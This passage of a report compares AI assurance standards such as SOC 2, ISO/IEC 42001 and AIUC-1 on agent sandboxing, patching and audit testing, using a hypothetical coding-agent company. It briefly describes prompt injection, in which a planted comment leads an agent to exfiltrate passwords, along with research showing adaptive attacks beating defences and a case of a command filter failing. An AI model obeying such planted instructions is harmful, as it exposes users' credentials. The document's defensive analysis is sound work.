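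SOC 2 would require Marlpit to keep its confidentiality promises on this server too. An auditor could check that one customer's key can't retrieve another customer's answers, but probably wouldn't examine the framework further. Marlpit would need dedicated machines only if it had promised them or had no other way to keep its commitments. ISO/IEC 42001 requires Marlpit to document its computing resources and assess how a leak would affect people, but lets it conclude that sharing is acceptable. The standards' flexibility does less harm here than with the agent, because sharing is cheaper and can also be a sound choice.

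### What developers and agencies recommend

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends isolating and segmenting agents, putting high-risk agents in separate domains, and denying them write access to logs. It tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk tasks. It asks for isolation "where possible" and doesn't specify the degree, so a company that followed it would still have to choose between a container and a microVM.

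NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance* treats three controls as mandatory: limits on outgoing connections, a block on writing files outside the project, and a block on changing configuration files. It only recommends separating the sandbox's kernel from the host's. These priorities make sense because an attacker who can have the agent send out a password doesn't need to look for a kernel flaw.

In January 2026 NIST asked for comments on the security of AI agents, and companies and trade groups replied in March. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reviews more than 80 substantive filings. The most common advice was to combine minimal permissions, isolation and controls on what agents do as they run. Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued for virtual machines over containers. Several filers said that companies need at least one fixed control outside the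 model, and two cited research in which attackers who adapted their methods beat defences against prompt injection and similar attacks more than 90% of the time. NIST's own *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that familiar security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

Instead of isolating an agent, companies often ask a person to approve each risky action. People get tired of this and may start approving requests without reading them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced such requests by 84% in the company's own use, because the agent could work freely within set limits. Fewer requests can save developers time and leave them more attention for those that remain, but the figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox would stop.

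Using another model to approve an agent's commands can fail. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, discusses a case in which a filter on Claude's commands allowed malware to start. Claude noticed the break-in, but the filter blocked its command to stop the malware. Willison concludes that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker. He later accepted a reader's point that this was not a classic prompt injection, since the model had never followed hidden instructions from the website. A sandbox limits the damage in either case.

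### Would compulsory sandboxing be too rigid?

Industry groups mostly want voluntary guidance. TechNet, which represents technology companies, told NIST that rigid or premature mandates "could freeze security approaches in place" before anybody knew which worked best, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Bank associations asked NIST not to prescribe a single implementation. These objections have some merit, because a rule requiring a container for every agent would have endorsed a boundary that failed repeatedly in AI systems, and some companies might have added no further protection.

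A strict rule could also break useful tools. A coding agent often needs to install packages, run tests and fetch documentation, and an approved list that is too short will stop it from doing so. The Record notes that one proposed safeguard against prompt injection would, as its author acknowledged, "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". A container or microVM may take longer to start than a very short task takes to run. The App Association, which represents small developers, warned NIST against assuming that everyone has the resources of a giant cloud company. Smaller firms can rent sandboxes from providers such as E2B, although that adds another supplier to assess.

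Voluntary guidance can also become harder to avoid over time. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to adopt it. They worry that a standard built around one company's design would give that company a lasting advantage.

But most of these objections concern rules about design. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, wants the government to define safety outcomes and let industry decide how to build agents. In the same filing, it supports "constrained execution environments", meaning some form of sandbox. SOC 2 already specifies outcomes, but Marlpit could meet them while its agent held a credential for every customer's code, so the outcomes would have to be more specific. A rule could, for example, require that code run by an agent be unable to read another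 customer's data, use credentials its task doesn't need, or contact an unapproved address.

An auditor could test each part of that rule, and Marlpit could meet it with a microVM, a user-space kernel or a carefully restricted process. A company whose agent only summarises the company's documents and never runs code might meet it without a sandbox.

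## Do the newer AI security standards close the gaps?

The newer standards narrow the gap on isolation but do little about patching. The most concrete of them, AIUC-1, requires outside testers to attack the agent at least every three months, which neither SOC 2 nor ISO/IEC 42001 does. But AIUC-1 makes both the sandbox and updates to the model's hosting software optional. The other schemes differ more in who checks compliance than in what they require, and several were still drafts at the start of 2026.

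### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a private American firm, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that audits against both standards, points out that AIUC-1, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, covers particular agents. The July 2026 release has 51 requirements in force. AIUC submitted the text with its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities.

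Most requirements have two lists, "control shoulds" and "control mays". The first appears to be the core that a company must cover. AIUC describes one control from the second list, human approval for sensitive actions, as supplemental and lets companies choose whether to include it. A few whole requirements are also optional, including one on letting users pause or stop the system.

| Requirement | In the "should" list | In the "may" list |
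|---|---|---|
| B006, the agent's actions | Restrict the agent to approved services; raise an alert if it tries to go further | Run its code in a sandbox with limits on files, network and credentials |
| B008, the hosting environment | Check who is calling; protect data in transit | Use up-to-date container images, scan dependencies, isolate by container, virtual machine or dedicated processor |
| B008, model files | Nothing specific | Check that nobody has altered the files; scan them for malicious code |
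| D003, tool calls | Allow only approved tools; cap their use; log the calls | Require a person's approval for sensitive operations |
| E006, suppliers | Assess the providers of models | Nothing |

If Marlpit covered only the "should" list, it would have to restrict its agent to approved services. If it enforced this on the network, a planted comment could no longer make the agent send passwords to a stranger's address. But AIUC's examples also include permission checks inside each service. These checks limit the agent's requests to other systems but not what a program started by the agent can read on the agent's machine. Marlpit could rely on them and still run the agent on the same machine as the gateway's keys.

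Another requirement, A008, might address that. It covers leaks of secrets, and its examples include storing credentials in a dedicated manager and fetching them only when a tool needs them. However, that control concerns credentials users provide so the agent can connect to other services. The gateway's keys belong to Marlpit, so auditors could disagree about whether the control covers them, depending on how literally they read it.

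AIUC-1 is stricter about what data the agent can see. A003 requires limits based on the task and the user's role. The agent's single account can read every customer's code, which would clearly breach that requirement. A005 requires Marlpit to keep customers' data apart. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, describes A001 to A007 as mandatory and argues that SOC 2 covers separation in the infrastructure but not in the agent's reasoning.

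The text is less clear about the shared model server. One of the examples under A005 is "strict logical and physical separation of customer data", which, taken literally, would stop Marlpit from serving two customers on one graphics processor. But this is only an example, and B008 lists a dedicated processor as an optional measure. Marlpit could reasonably keep its shared server if it showed that one customer's requests could not return another's data.

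The standard also covers the code an agent writes for customers, which the secure coding controls in ISO/IEC 27001 probably miss. B010 would require Marlpit to have safeguards against common web flaws in that code and against risky dependencies, such as nonexistent or abandoned packages. This is a real addition for a coding assistant, but it improves the customer's software and does nothing to confine the agent while it works.

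### Patching and suppliers under AIUC-1

AIUC-1 sets no patch deadline. Its clearest wording on patching, about up-to-date container images and scanning for known vulnerabilities, is in the optional list of B008. Another optional control, under C002, covers scanning models and machine-learning libraries before release. One of the "should" items calls for a company to set timelines, based on severity, for fixing what attack tests find, but the company chooses the timelines.

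Marlpit could probably keep its quarterly patch review under these standards. If somebody published a flaw in its serving framework the day after a review, the "should" controls would not clearly oblige Marlpit to act before the next review. An attack test might expose the flaw, particularly since B004 calls for simulated attacks on the system's public endpoints. But a tester trying to trick the agent with cleverly worded text has no particular reason to attack the server's code.

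The supplier requirement, E006, also doesn't address Marlpit's main worry. It covers "foundation and upstream model providers", so Marlpit would have to assess whoever made its open-weight model, including the maker's security measures, and keep the records. It doesn't cover the volunteers who maintain the gateway and the serving framework, because they don't provide models. D003 restricts the agent to approved third-party tools, and E009 requires logs of outside connections, which would help Marlpit reconstruct an incident. Neither requires Marlpit to check whether an approved tool has a known flaw.

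### What the attack tests add

An accredited auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba. AIUC then runs technical tests, including thousands of adversarial prompts, and decides whether to issue a certificate. The tests recur at least quarterly and the whole assessment annually. Schellman (2026), which became the first authorised auditor in February 2026, says the test scenarios come from real incidents.

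For an agent like Marlpit's, AIUC-1's testing requirement matters more than its list of controls. D004 requires outside experts to test whether the agent's tools can carry out unauthorised actions or reach restricted information. A tester could plant instructions in a project and watch whether the agent collected the passwords. If it did, the access reviews and firewall settings that might satisfy a SOC 2 auditor wouldn't help Marlpit. A company with no sandbox could therefore fail the test even though AIUC-1 doesn't require one.

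How often it would fail is harder to say, because the published requirements set no pass mark. Tests built from past incidents also favour defences that recognise past attacks. In the research cited to NIST, attackers who adapted their methods usually beat such defences, so a filter that does well in a quarterly test might still do badly against a patient attacker. An agent with no passwords and no open internet connection is much less exposed if a filter performs worse against real attackers than in tests. For agents that run code, it would have been better to make the sandbox compulsory.

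Testers come every three months, and a company can change its model or give its agent a new tool the day after they leave. AIUC-1 requires the company to define which changes need approval, including the choice of model and changes to guardrails, and to run its own tests before those changes go live. AIUC went further in its advice to the Financial Stability Board, recommending a new assessment after changes to things like tools, permissions, code execution or hosting. That would be a sensible rule for the certificate as well.

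AIUC's public claims about the certificate are inconsistent. When Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, announced its certification in May, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani said auditors could now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". In its July submission, to which Dattani contributed, AIUC stated that neither assurance nor certification should imply a guarantee of safety. The July statement is more credible. AIUC also warns in the submission that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a customer has configured the agent properly. A Marlpit customer who gave the agent a project full of live credentials would be an example.

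### The AICPA's partnership with AIUC

In October 2026 the AICPA partnered with AIUC on an AI assurance certification that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The two organizations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). On 24 November the AICPA's *Journal of Accountancy* released a podcast on what the combination adds.

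In July 2025, Cathy Cobey, who leads EY's work on responsible AI, told an AICPA webcast that assurance would probably need new frameworks that cover AI outcomes as well as governance controls (Arman, 2025, *A&A Focus recap*). AIUC-1's attack tests are one response to that need.

The combination would give a buyer of Marlpit's assistant evidence about both the agent and the company behind it. It would not set a patch deadline or require a sandbox, because neither half does. As with any SOC 2+ examination, buyers should check that the accountant tested the extra requirements. The AICPA's draft points of focus on AI are a separate proposal.

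Adoption is still early. Sensiba gained full accreditation in November 2026 and calls itself one of only a few firms to have it. Its trial audit was of Cresta, which has an AI platform for customer service. Fieldguide already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report when it added AIUC-1, so at least some adopters treat the new standard as a supplement.

### Who profits from the certificate

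AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates. It also sells insurance for AI agents. Its founders argue that the insurance keeps them strict, because AIUC would bear the losses on a badly certified agent. The argument holds only to the extent that AIUC bears those losses itself. If another insurer carried most of the risk and AIUC earned a commission, AIUC would have more reason to certify leniently.

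AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". The warning applies to AIUC-1, because a blind spot in one company's tests would carry over to every certified agent. Other organizations that praise the standard also have an interest in it. Schellman and Sensiba sell the audits, Fieldguide's software supports them, and the AICPA represents the accountants who would do more of them. This doesn't make the tests worthless, but praise from these organizations is weak evidence that the standard works.

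### The AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop AIUC-1, also runs its own scheme. Its AI Controls Matrix extends an older catalogue for cloud services and had 243 controls when first published in July 2025. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it explicitly covers isolation, with controls on AI sandboxing and on security boundaries for agents. Another control covers caches, which is relevant because customers of a shared model server might otherwise detect each other's saved work.

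On patching, the older cloud catalogue already requires scans at least monthly and a process for both scheduled and emergency fixes. It also requires companies to look for updates to the third-party and open-source libraries they use, so Marlpit could hardly leave out its gateway, which it might omit from a vendor list under SOC 2. But the company decides how long each fix may take, based on its own view of the risk.

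Version 1.1 of the matrix comes with separate guidance for different kinds of company. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers* call for audit policies that cover the infrastructure on which models run, so audits should include the serving layer. Its *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers*, for companies that build applications, recommend an assessment by people independent of the development team at least once a year and after significant changes. Replacing the model would surely count as a significant change.

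However, some of the matrix's controls add paperwork. For the control on audit planning, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* tell auditors to review risk registers, examine policies on how often audits happen, confirm who is responsible, and look for records of action on past findings. An auditor could complete every step without looking at a running system. That is reasonable for a planning control, but buyers should keep in mind that many of the matrix's numerous controls are of this kind.

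The sandboxing control in the matrix can be tested, but a listing on the alliance's public register for AI services, STAR for AI, is not in itself evidence that anybody outside the company tested it. The register launched in October 2025. At the first level, a company assesses itself against the matrix. The second level, as launched, built on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Marlpit already has one, and its certification body had no Annex A control on sandboxing to check.

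### HITRUST's AI security assessment

HITRUST, an American company best known for security certificates in healthcare, introduced an AI security assessment at the end of 2024. It adds as many as 44 requirements to an ordinary HITRUST assessment. An outside assessor tests whether the company meets them, and HITRUST reviews the assessor's work before issuing a certificate, which lasts one or two years depending on the type. HITRUST, which also sells the scheme, writes the requirements itself, so the controls at two certified companies have less room to differ than those at two companies with SOC 2 reports.

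One of HITRUST's AI requirements covers access to models, and HITRUST links it to guidance from the US National Security Agency on strict access controls and from ENISA on least privilege. Another limits who may interact with a model, and for this HITRUST cites the agencies' guidance and MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI. An assessor can test both, for instance by trying to log in with an account that should have no access.

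Requirements like these protect the model from people, but Marlpit's larger problem is what its agent can reach after taking instructions from a file that an authorised customer has opened. An access rule for users would not stop this. HITRUST leaves ordinary patching to the general assessment to which the AI requirements are attached, which is reasonable because a flaw in a serving framework is an ordinary software flaw.

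### NIST, ETSI and the AI Act

NIST's control overlays select controls from its SP 800-53 catalogue and adapt them to a particular use. In August 2025 NIST published a concept paper that proposed overlays for five uses of AI, including single agents and several agents working together.

The catalogue already has the controls on process isolation and network boundaries that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. Its control on flaws requires an organisation to install security updates within a set period, but lets the organisation choose the period. An overlay could set that period for serving frameworks or require a sandbox for agents that run code, which would make it more specific than anything in SOC 2. If the overlay only selected the control without setting the period, Marlpit could still choose one quarter.

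NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, is looser. It applies the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to three subjects: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The framework's outcome on software is that an organisation maintains, replaces and removes it in proportion to the risk. That can help a company set priorities, but it gives an auditor no more to hold Marlpit to than CC7.1 does. NIST doesn't certify anyone against the profile or the framework.

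European work on AI security standards began with the UK Government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, a voluntary code whose principles cover AI systems from design to end of life. Sotiropoulos explains in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, written for the British government, that the code would be the basis for a specification from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. ETSI published the specification in 2025 and has since turned it into a full European standard, EN 304 223.

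The code has principles on security updates and the supply chain. It requires developers to provide updates and patches where possible, but it sets no deadline, and "where possible" is open to broad interpretation. It also says an AI system should get only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. That rule would apply directly to the agent's access to every customer's code, and a tester could check it. ETSI writes standards but doesn't certify companies against them, so a company that claims to follow EN 304 223 may not have been independently assessed.

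CEN and its sister organisation CENELEC are drafting harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act. These are voluntary, but once the EU has formally listed a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching part of the Act. The draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public enquiry in October 2025, and a separate draft, prEN 18282, covers cybersecurity.

The Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change how the system behaves. Prompt injection fits that description. But the Act does not prescribe a sandbox or a patch window, so any detail would have to come from the cybersecurity standard. A general coding assistant probably isn't a high-risk system. For most high-risk uses, the maker assesses its own conformity.

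### Which schemes add something an auditor can test?

| Scheme | Isolation | Patching | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Access controls; network segmentation is a point to consider | Timely, under the company's own policy | Accounting firm, usually every year |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No specific control | The company's own update process | Certification body, every year |
| AIUC-1 | Approved services only; sandbox optional | Optional | Auditor every year, AIUC every three months |
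| AI Controls Matrix | Controls on sandboxing and agent boundaries | Monthly scans in the parent catalogue; the company schedules fixes | The company itself at the first level of STAR for AI |
| HITRUST's AI assessment | Limits on access to models | Left to the general assessment | Outside assessor, then HITRUST |
| NIST overlays and profile | Process isolation in the parent catalogue | The organisation sets the period | No NIST certificate |
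| ETSI EN 304 223 and the UK code | Only the permissions the system needs | Updates where possible | No ETSI certificate |
| AI Act and its draft standards | Resistance to attack, for high-risk systems | No fixed period in the Act | Usually the maker |

AIUC-1 adds the most requirements that are specific enough to test and that outsiders do test. HITRUST's access rules also meet both conditions, but they are less relevant to agents. The matrix's sandboxing control and the British rule on permissions are specific enough to test, but a company can adopt either without an outside test. NIST's profile and the matrix's controls on audit planning would mainly give Marlpit more documents to write.

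If Marlpit wanted to improve its agent's isolation, AIUC-1 with the optional sandbox would be the best choice here. For patching, it would gain more from an ordinary technical rulebook. A 14-day patching limit like the one in Cyber Essentials would force Marlpit to change its quarterly review, even though that rule wasn't written for AI.

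## How do auditors tell a documented control from a working one?

Under AIUC-1, outside testers attack the agent every three months. SOC 2 and ISO auditors work mainly from interviews and records. This method works reasonably well for finding controls that staff routinely ignore but poorly for finding controls that fail occasionally, and it can't find failures on a server that nobody told the auditor about.

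### The SOC 2 examination

Before testing starts, the company's managers make choices that shape the result. According to KPMG's *SOC2* (2025), they decide which services the examination covers, which categories of criteria apply, whether the report is Type 1 or Type 2, how long a period it covers and how to treat suppliers. They write the system description and sign an assertion that the description is accurate and the controls are well designed. For a Type 2 report, they also assert that the controls worked throughout the period. The auditor tests these claims and gives an opinion on them.

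ContractPod Technologies' *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), for example, covers AI contract-management software for the period from October 2023 to September 2024. The accounting firm A-LIGN did the testing and stated that it had examined only the criteria and controls that management specified, not all of the company's operations.

For a Type 1 report, Marlpit could show its patching policy, the tool that installs updates and perhaps one recent ticket. For a Type 2 report, it would have to show that staff followed the policy all year. A legal commentary on Mondaq calls a SOC 2 report a "point-in-time snapshot", which is accurate for Type 1 but understates what Type 2 covers.

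A Type 2 report can't show that a control works, though, if the control never operated during the period. ContractPod Technologies listed installing patches among the ways it restores its systems after an incident. A-LIGN tested this by reading policies and the guides for building critical systems. The company had reported no significant incidents, so there may have been no recovery to examine. If Marlpit wrote an emergency patching procedure and had no emergency that year, its auditor would likewise have no emergency patching to examine.

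A-LIGN describes four ways of testing. Applied to Marlpit's patching, they would look like this.

| Method | What the auditor does | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Has the head of the platform team explain the quarterly review | The answer may describe the policy and not the practice |
| Watching | Looks on while an engineer installs a patch | People take more care with an auditor in the room |
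| Inspecting | Reads tickets and scan results for a sample of patches | The records may leave out some systems |
| Redoing | Repeats the vulnerability scan and compares the results | The scan shows only that day's state |

Most auditors combine several kinds of test, and asking alone is weak evidence. In its report on ContractPod Technologies, A-LIGN tested the criteria that matter most for patching, CC6.8 to CC8.1, only by asking and inspecting. For example, it inspected scan results for a sample of months to check that the company had scanned monthly and taken "remedial actions" where necessary. The report lists no control with a patching deadline under CC7.1 or CC8.1, so A-LIGN had no deadline to test there.

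### What a sample of 25 can miss

Suppose Marlpit installed 400 patches during the year, and its auditor picked 25 at random and compared each ticket with Marlpit's own policy. A patch counts as late only if it took longer than that policy allows, so a patch that waited 85 days could be on time under a quarterly review.

If 2% of the patches were late, each of the 25 the auditor picked would have a 98% chance of being on time. The auditor would therefore have about a 60% chance (0.98^25) of finding no late patches.

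| Share of patches that were late | Late patches among the 400 | Chance that the sample contains none of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 60% |
| 5% | 20 | 28% |
| 10% | 40 | 7% |

These figures are for independent picks. An auditor who never picks the same patch twice has better odds, by about one percentage point at most.

A clean sample is therefore good evidence that a company is not late with one patch in ten, but poor evidence that it is not late with one in fifty. In the second case, the auditor would have to check about 125 of the 400 patches to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the eight late ones. That is five times the work, and most buyers would probably not want to pay for it.

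Random sampling also gives every patch the same chance of being checked, however important it is. If one of the 400 fixed a flaw in the serving framework that attackers were already exploiting, the sample of 25 had only a one in sixteen chance of including it. An auditor can do much better with little extra work by checking every critical patch on exposed servers and sampling the rest.

When the auditor finds a late patch, the report should record it as an exception, a case in which the control didn't work as described. One exception in 25 doesn't by itself determine the opinion. The auditor may ask why it happened, test more patches, and consider whether another control limited the harm. The auditor gives a qualified opinion only if the failures mean that the company missed a criterion. A qualified opinion states that the controls were effective except in a named respect. A buyer who reads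 only the opinion page would miss an exception that the auditor judged tolerable.

Buyers often can't do this arithmetic themselves. A-LIGN refers to "a sample of" months, changes or incidents without saying how many. The practice is old. The PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of listed American companies, has archived a 1995 interpretation about an earlier kind of service auditor's report. The interpretation told auditors who found exceptions to state the sample size and the number and nature of the exceptions, while those who found none could write "No relevant exceptions noted". But buyers need the sample size most when the auditor found no exceptions, because sixty clean tickets are much stronger evidence than three.

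The auditor also has to choose a sample size that suits the client. The AICPA told its peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work, that identical sample sizes and tests across clients can mean an engagement breaches professional standards, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026).

### A server that is on no list

Sampling error matters less than whether the list of 400 patches is complete. The list is probably an export from Marlpit's ticketing system. Suppose an engineer rented a GPU server in March to try out a new model, a customer came to depend on the server, and nobody added it to the inventory. Marlpit's patching tool doesn't cover the server, so there are no tickets for it. The auditor could check all 400 patches instead of 25, find every one on time, and still not learn that the server has gone without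 updates since March.

An auditor can look for such gaps by comparing the inventory with a source that the engineers don't maintain, such as the cloud provider's list of running machines or its monthly bill. If the engineer had rented the machine from a different provider, neither would show it, but Marlpit's accounts department would have the invoice. Auditors are supposed to consider whether a client's list is complete before they rely on it, but they use their own judgement about how much to check, and a busy auditor may accept the export as it is.

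A complete list of servers isn't enough either, because a fix that nobody installed leaves no ticket. The auditor has to start from published fixes instead of tickets. They could take five security notices that the serving framework's maintainers issued during the year and ask Marlpit to show which version each server was running a month after each notice. This would take an afternoon and would reveal both slow patching and packages that Marlpit's scanner doesn't cover.

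### Three kinds of evidence for a sandbox

Suppose Marlpit has now put its agent in a sandbox that may contact only a short list of approved addresses, and wants its next SOC 2 report to cover this control.

The weakest evidence Marlpit could offer is a screenshot of the setting. Its staff choose which screen to capture, and the picture shows one machine at one moment, possibly in a test environment. Sitting with an engineer as they open the page would remove some of the auditor's doubts.

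A configuration export is better because it contains the rules for every machine. The auditor might see, for example, that somebody allowed all outgoing traffic during an outage in May and never removed the rule. But an export shows only the rules Marlpit set. Another set of rules may override them, or a new version of the agent may start its containers in a way that bypasses them.

The strongest of the three is an attempt to break the rule. The auditor, or an engineer with the auditor watching, starts an ordinary agent job and has it try to contact an address that isn't on the list. The connection should fail and leave an entry in the log. The same job should also contact an approved address, to rule out a network outage as the cause of the failure. The test takes a few minutes, but it covers only one route on one day, and data might still leave through an approved service. For a Type 2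 report, Marlpit could automate the test to run daily, and the auditor could repeat one of the runs.

A-LIGN's work at ContractPod Technologies included both kinds of evidence. To check that staff couldn't freely install software, it inspected the warning that appears when an employee tries. It tested the anonymous hotline for reporting misconduct by watching an employee call it. It didn't test the firewall live. To check that the firewall blocks any connection that isn't explicitly permitted, it inspected the network diagram and the firewall's rules. An outside company also carried out a penetration test every year, and A-LIGN inspected the results. An auditor who relies on such a test should check that the testers could reach the part in question. For example, a penetration test of Marlpit's website wouldn't show what its agent can contact.

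### The ISO route

Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for auditing management systems, which divides the first audit into two stages. In the first stage, the auditor reads the company's documents and decides whether it is ready for the second. For Marlpit's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, these documents would include the scope, the risk assessment, the statement of applicability and the internal audit results.

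In the second stage, traditionally done on site, the auditor looks for controls in operation. An auditor might ask the platform team for the minutes of the last patch review, pick a decision from them and ask an engineer to show the server where it took effect. Much of this can now happen by video. If a company's servers are in somebody else's data centre, visiting its office adds little to what the auditor could learn about those servers remotely.

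When the company hasn't met a requirement, the auditor records a nonconformity. If Marlpit held one of its quarterly patch reviews three weeks late, the nonconformity would probably be minor, but if it had never held one, it would probably be major, because that would cast doubt on whether the management system worked at all. Before issuing a certificate, the certification body has to verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity. For a minor one, it only has to accept the company's plan to correct it, so a newly certified company can have known faults that it hasn't yet fixed.

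An ISO auditor also judges a late patch differently from a SOC 2 auditor. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to have a system for finding its own failures. If Marlpit found the late patch, recorded it and corrected the cause, the episode could count in its favour. Failing to notice it before the auditor did would be worse than the delay itself.

Surveillance audits follow at least once a year, but they don't have to repeat the whole audit. The auditor checks some items every time, such as internal audits, management reviews and earlier nonconformities, and covers the rest over the three-year cycle. The auditor might therefore examine Marlpit's patching closely only once or twice in that time. The buyer normally sees only the certificate, which doesn't list the tests or the minor nonconformities.

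ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 to supplement the general standard for certification bodies with requirements for those that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that a new certification market needs specific criteria for the competence of certifiers' staff. The standard also covers conflicts of interest, the scope of certification, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. It appeared about nineteen months after ISO/IEC 42001, so the earliest certificates are based on audits done without it.

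ISO/IEC 42006 has a compulsory annex on audit time, which should prevent the cheapest certifiers from rushing through an audit in a day. The final draft based audit time partly on the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, with factors for adjusting it. Headcount is a sensible measure of how many interviews an auditor needs to do, but a worse measure of how much software there is to check, particularly at a company where a few engineers run many agents. None of the headings in ISO's published text concerns testing an AI system, so a competent auditor with plenty of time could still complete the audit without testing Marlpit's sandbox.

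### How AI components drop out of scope

A company can also keep a weak component out of the auditor's tests without hiding anything, either by leaving a supplier or the customer responsible for it or by omitting it from the system description.

Management chooses between two methods for handling suppliers, known as subservice organisations, according to a comparison of examinations that the US Department of Labor (2022) published. Under the inclusive method, the system description covers the supplier's relevant controls and the auditor tests them. Under the carve-out method, the auditor leaves them out. Carve-outs are more common because the inclusive method needs the supplier's cooperation, which a small company is unlikely to get from a large cloud provider.

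ContractPod Technologies carved Microsoft's Azure cloud out of its report, and A-LIGN states that it didn't evaluate Azure's controls. The report lists the controls that Azure should have, such as those for building access, cooling, backups and automatic recovery. It lists none for keeping one cloud customer's programs separate from another's, although customers depend on Azure for that too. Azure has its own SOC reports, which ContractPod Technologies reviews, but a buyer who wants to know about that separation has to get those reports as well.

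The auditor's opinion depends on controls that the auditor didn't test. Management at ContractPod Technologies asserted that its controls achieved its commitments "if" its suppliers' and customers' complementary controls also worked. Automation Consultants (2025) used almost the same wording in a report for April to October 2025. This language is standard, and it means that a clean opinion doesn't show whether the suppliers' and customers' controls worked.

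AI providers can get even less prominence. ContractPod Technologies lists OpenAI and Anthropic as "Large Language Model Services" in a table of software, next to Microsoft Office, and names only Azure as a subservice organisation. This may be justified if, for instance, the models receive little customer data or run inside the Azure service. But the company's AI analyst reads customers' contracts, so a buyer should ask what the providers receive and whose controls protect it.

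The same report leaves nine controls to customers, who must protect the data they send by appropriate methods and review the system's input and output for completeness and accuracy. It is reasonable to ask this of a law department, but Marlpit's rule about keeping passwords out of the code would shift much more of the risk to customers.

Finally, the system description may omit a product. Marlpit could describe its coding assistant and leave out the agent because it was still a "preview" when the period began, even if half its customers were using it by the end. A-LIGN warns that a description meets the common needs of many readers and may omit things that matter to a particular one. If Marlpit omitted the agent, carved out its cloud host and left passwords to the customer, the auditor would examine only the login page, the support desk, the office network and the model server, and could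 properly give a clean opinion on those.

### Meeting the text and missing the aim

The best evidence of how an audit can satisfy a standard without achieving its purpose comes from forensic science. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota et al., 2026) examines ASB 018, an American standard for testing software that analyses DNA from crime scenes. The software estimates how strongly a sample points to a suspect, and courts may accept the result partly because the laboratory has tested the software under a recognised standard.

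The researchers compared the standard's wording with five test reports on a program called STRmix, from laboratories in New York City, Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland. They found that all five could be read as compliant but fell short of the standard's aims at every stage, from choosing what to test to reporting the results.

The software's answer depends on an analyst's estimate of how many people contributed to a DNA sample. Two laboratories tested the software with the true number, which nobody knows in a real case. The risk is large, because in one of the New York studies, where analysts did make the estimate, they put the number too low for 25 of 40 samples from five people. ASB 018 required the laboratories to examine accuracy and users' input, but it didn't require them to examine the two together.

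The same mistake can happen in a SOC 2 audit. An auditor can confirm under CC6.1 that Marlpit keeps an inventory, and under CC8.1 that a sample of its patches went through approval, without checking the patches against the inventory. Both tests would pass, and the forgotten model server would stay unpatched.

The other causes Jin and colleagues identify are also familiar. ASB 018 included instructions to "address" accuracy and carry out "sufficient" studies but defined neither term, so the number of five-person mixtures in the main experiments ranged from 17 in one study to 40 in another. The words "timely" and "considers" are similarly vague in SOC 2. None of the reports used the recorded failures to limit the kinds of DNA sample the software should handle, and several described errors as "not unexpected".

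The comparison with SOC 2 has limits. The researchers read the requirements in the most permissive way to show what the standard could allow, and an accreditor might be stricter. Only one of the five reports claimed to comply, and three were older than the standard. The laboratories were testing software for their own use, with some signs that its developer had done part of the work, whereas a SOC 2 auditor has to be independent. The study doesn't measure how often SOC 2 audits go wrong in this way, but it gives a worked example of how this can happen without dishonesty.

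People may also believe a control works but be unable to prove it. In ACA Group's *Most firms use human review of AI outputs* (2026), a survey of 261 compliance staff at financial firms, 81% agreed that their oversight of AI suited the risk, but only 51% were confident that they could document it at short notice. Some firms that can't document their oversight may supervise their AI well, but an auditor can't distinguish them from firms that only think they do, and so can't give them credit.

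The survey also suggests that AI policies are much more common than technical controls. Among firms that had adopted AI, 89% had a policy on how employees use it. Only 38% of firms had a formal programme for testing AI output, and no single technical control was in use at more than 36%. ACA Group sells compliance services, many of the respondents are its clients, and the answers are self-reported estimates. The questions concern supervision of AI tools rather than sandboxes or patches. Still, if firms in a heavily regulated industry write AI policies long before they build AI controls, an auditor should expect the same elsewhere and ask to see the control.

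### Reasonable assurance

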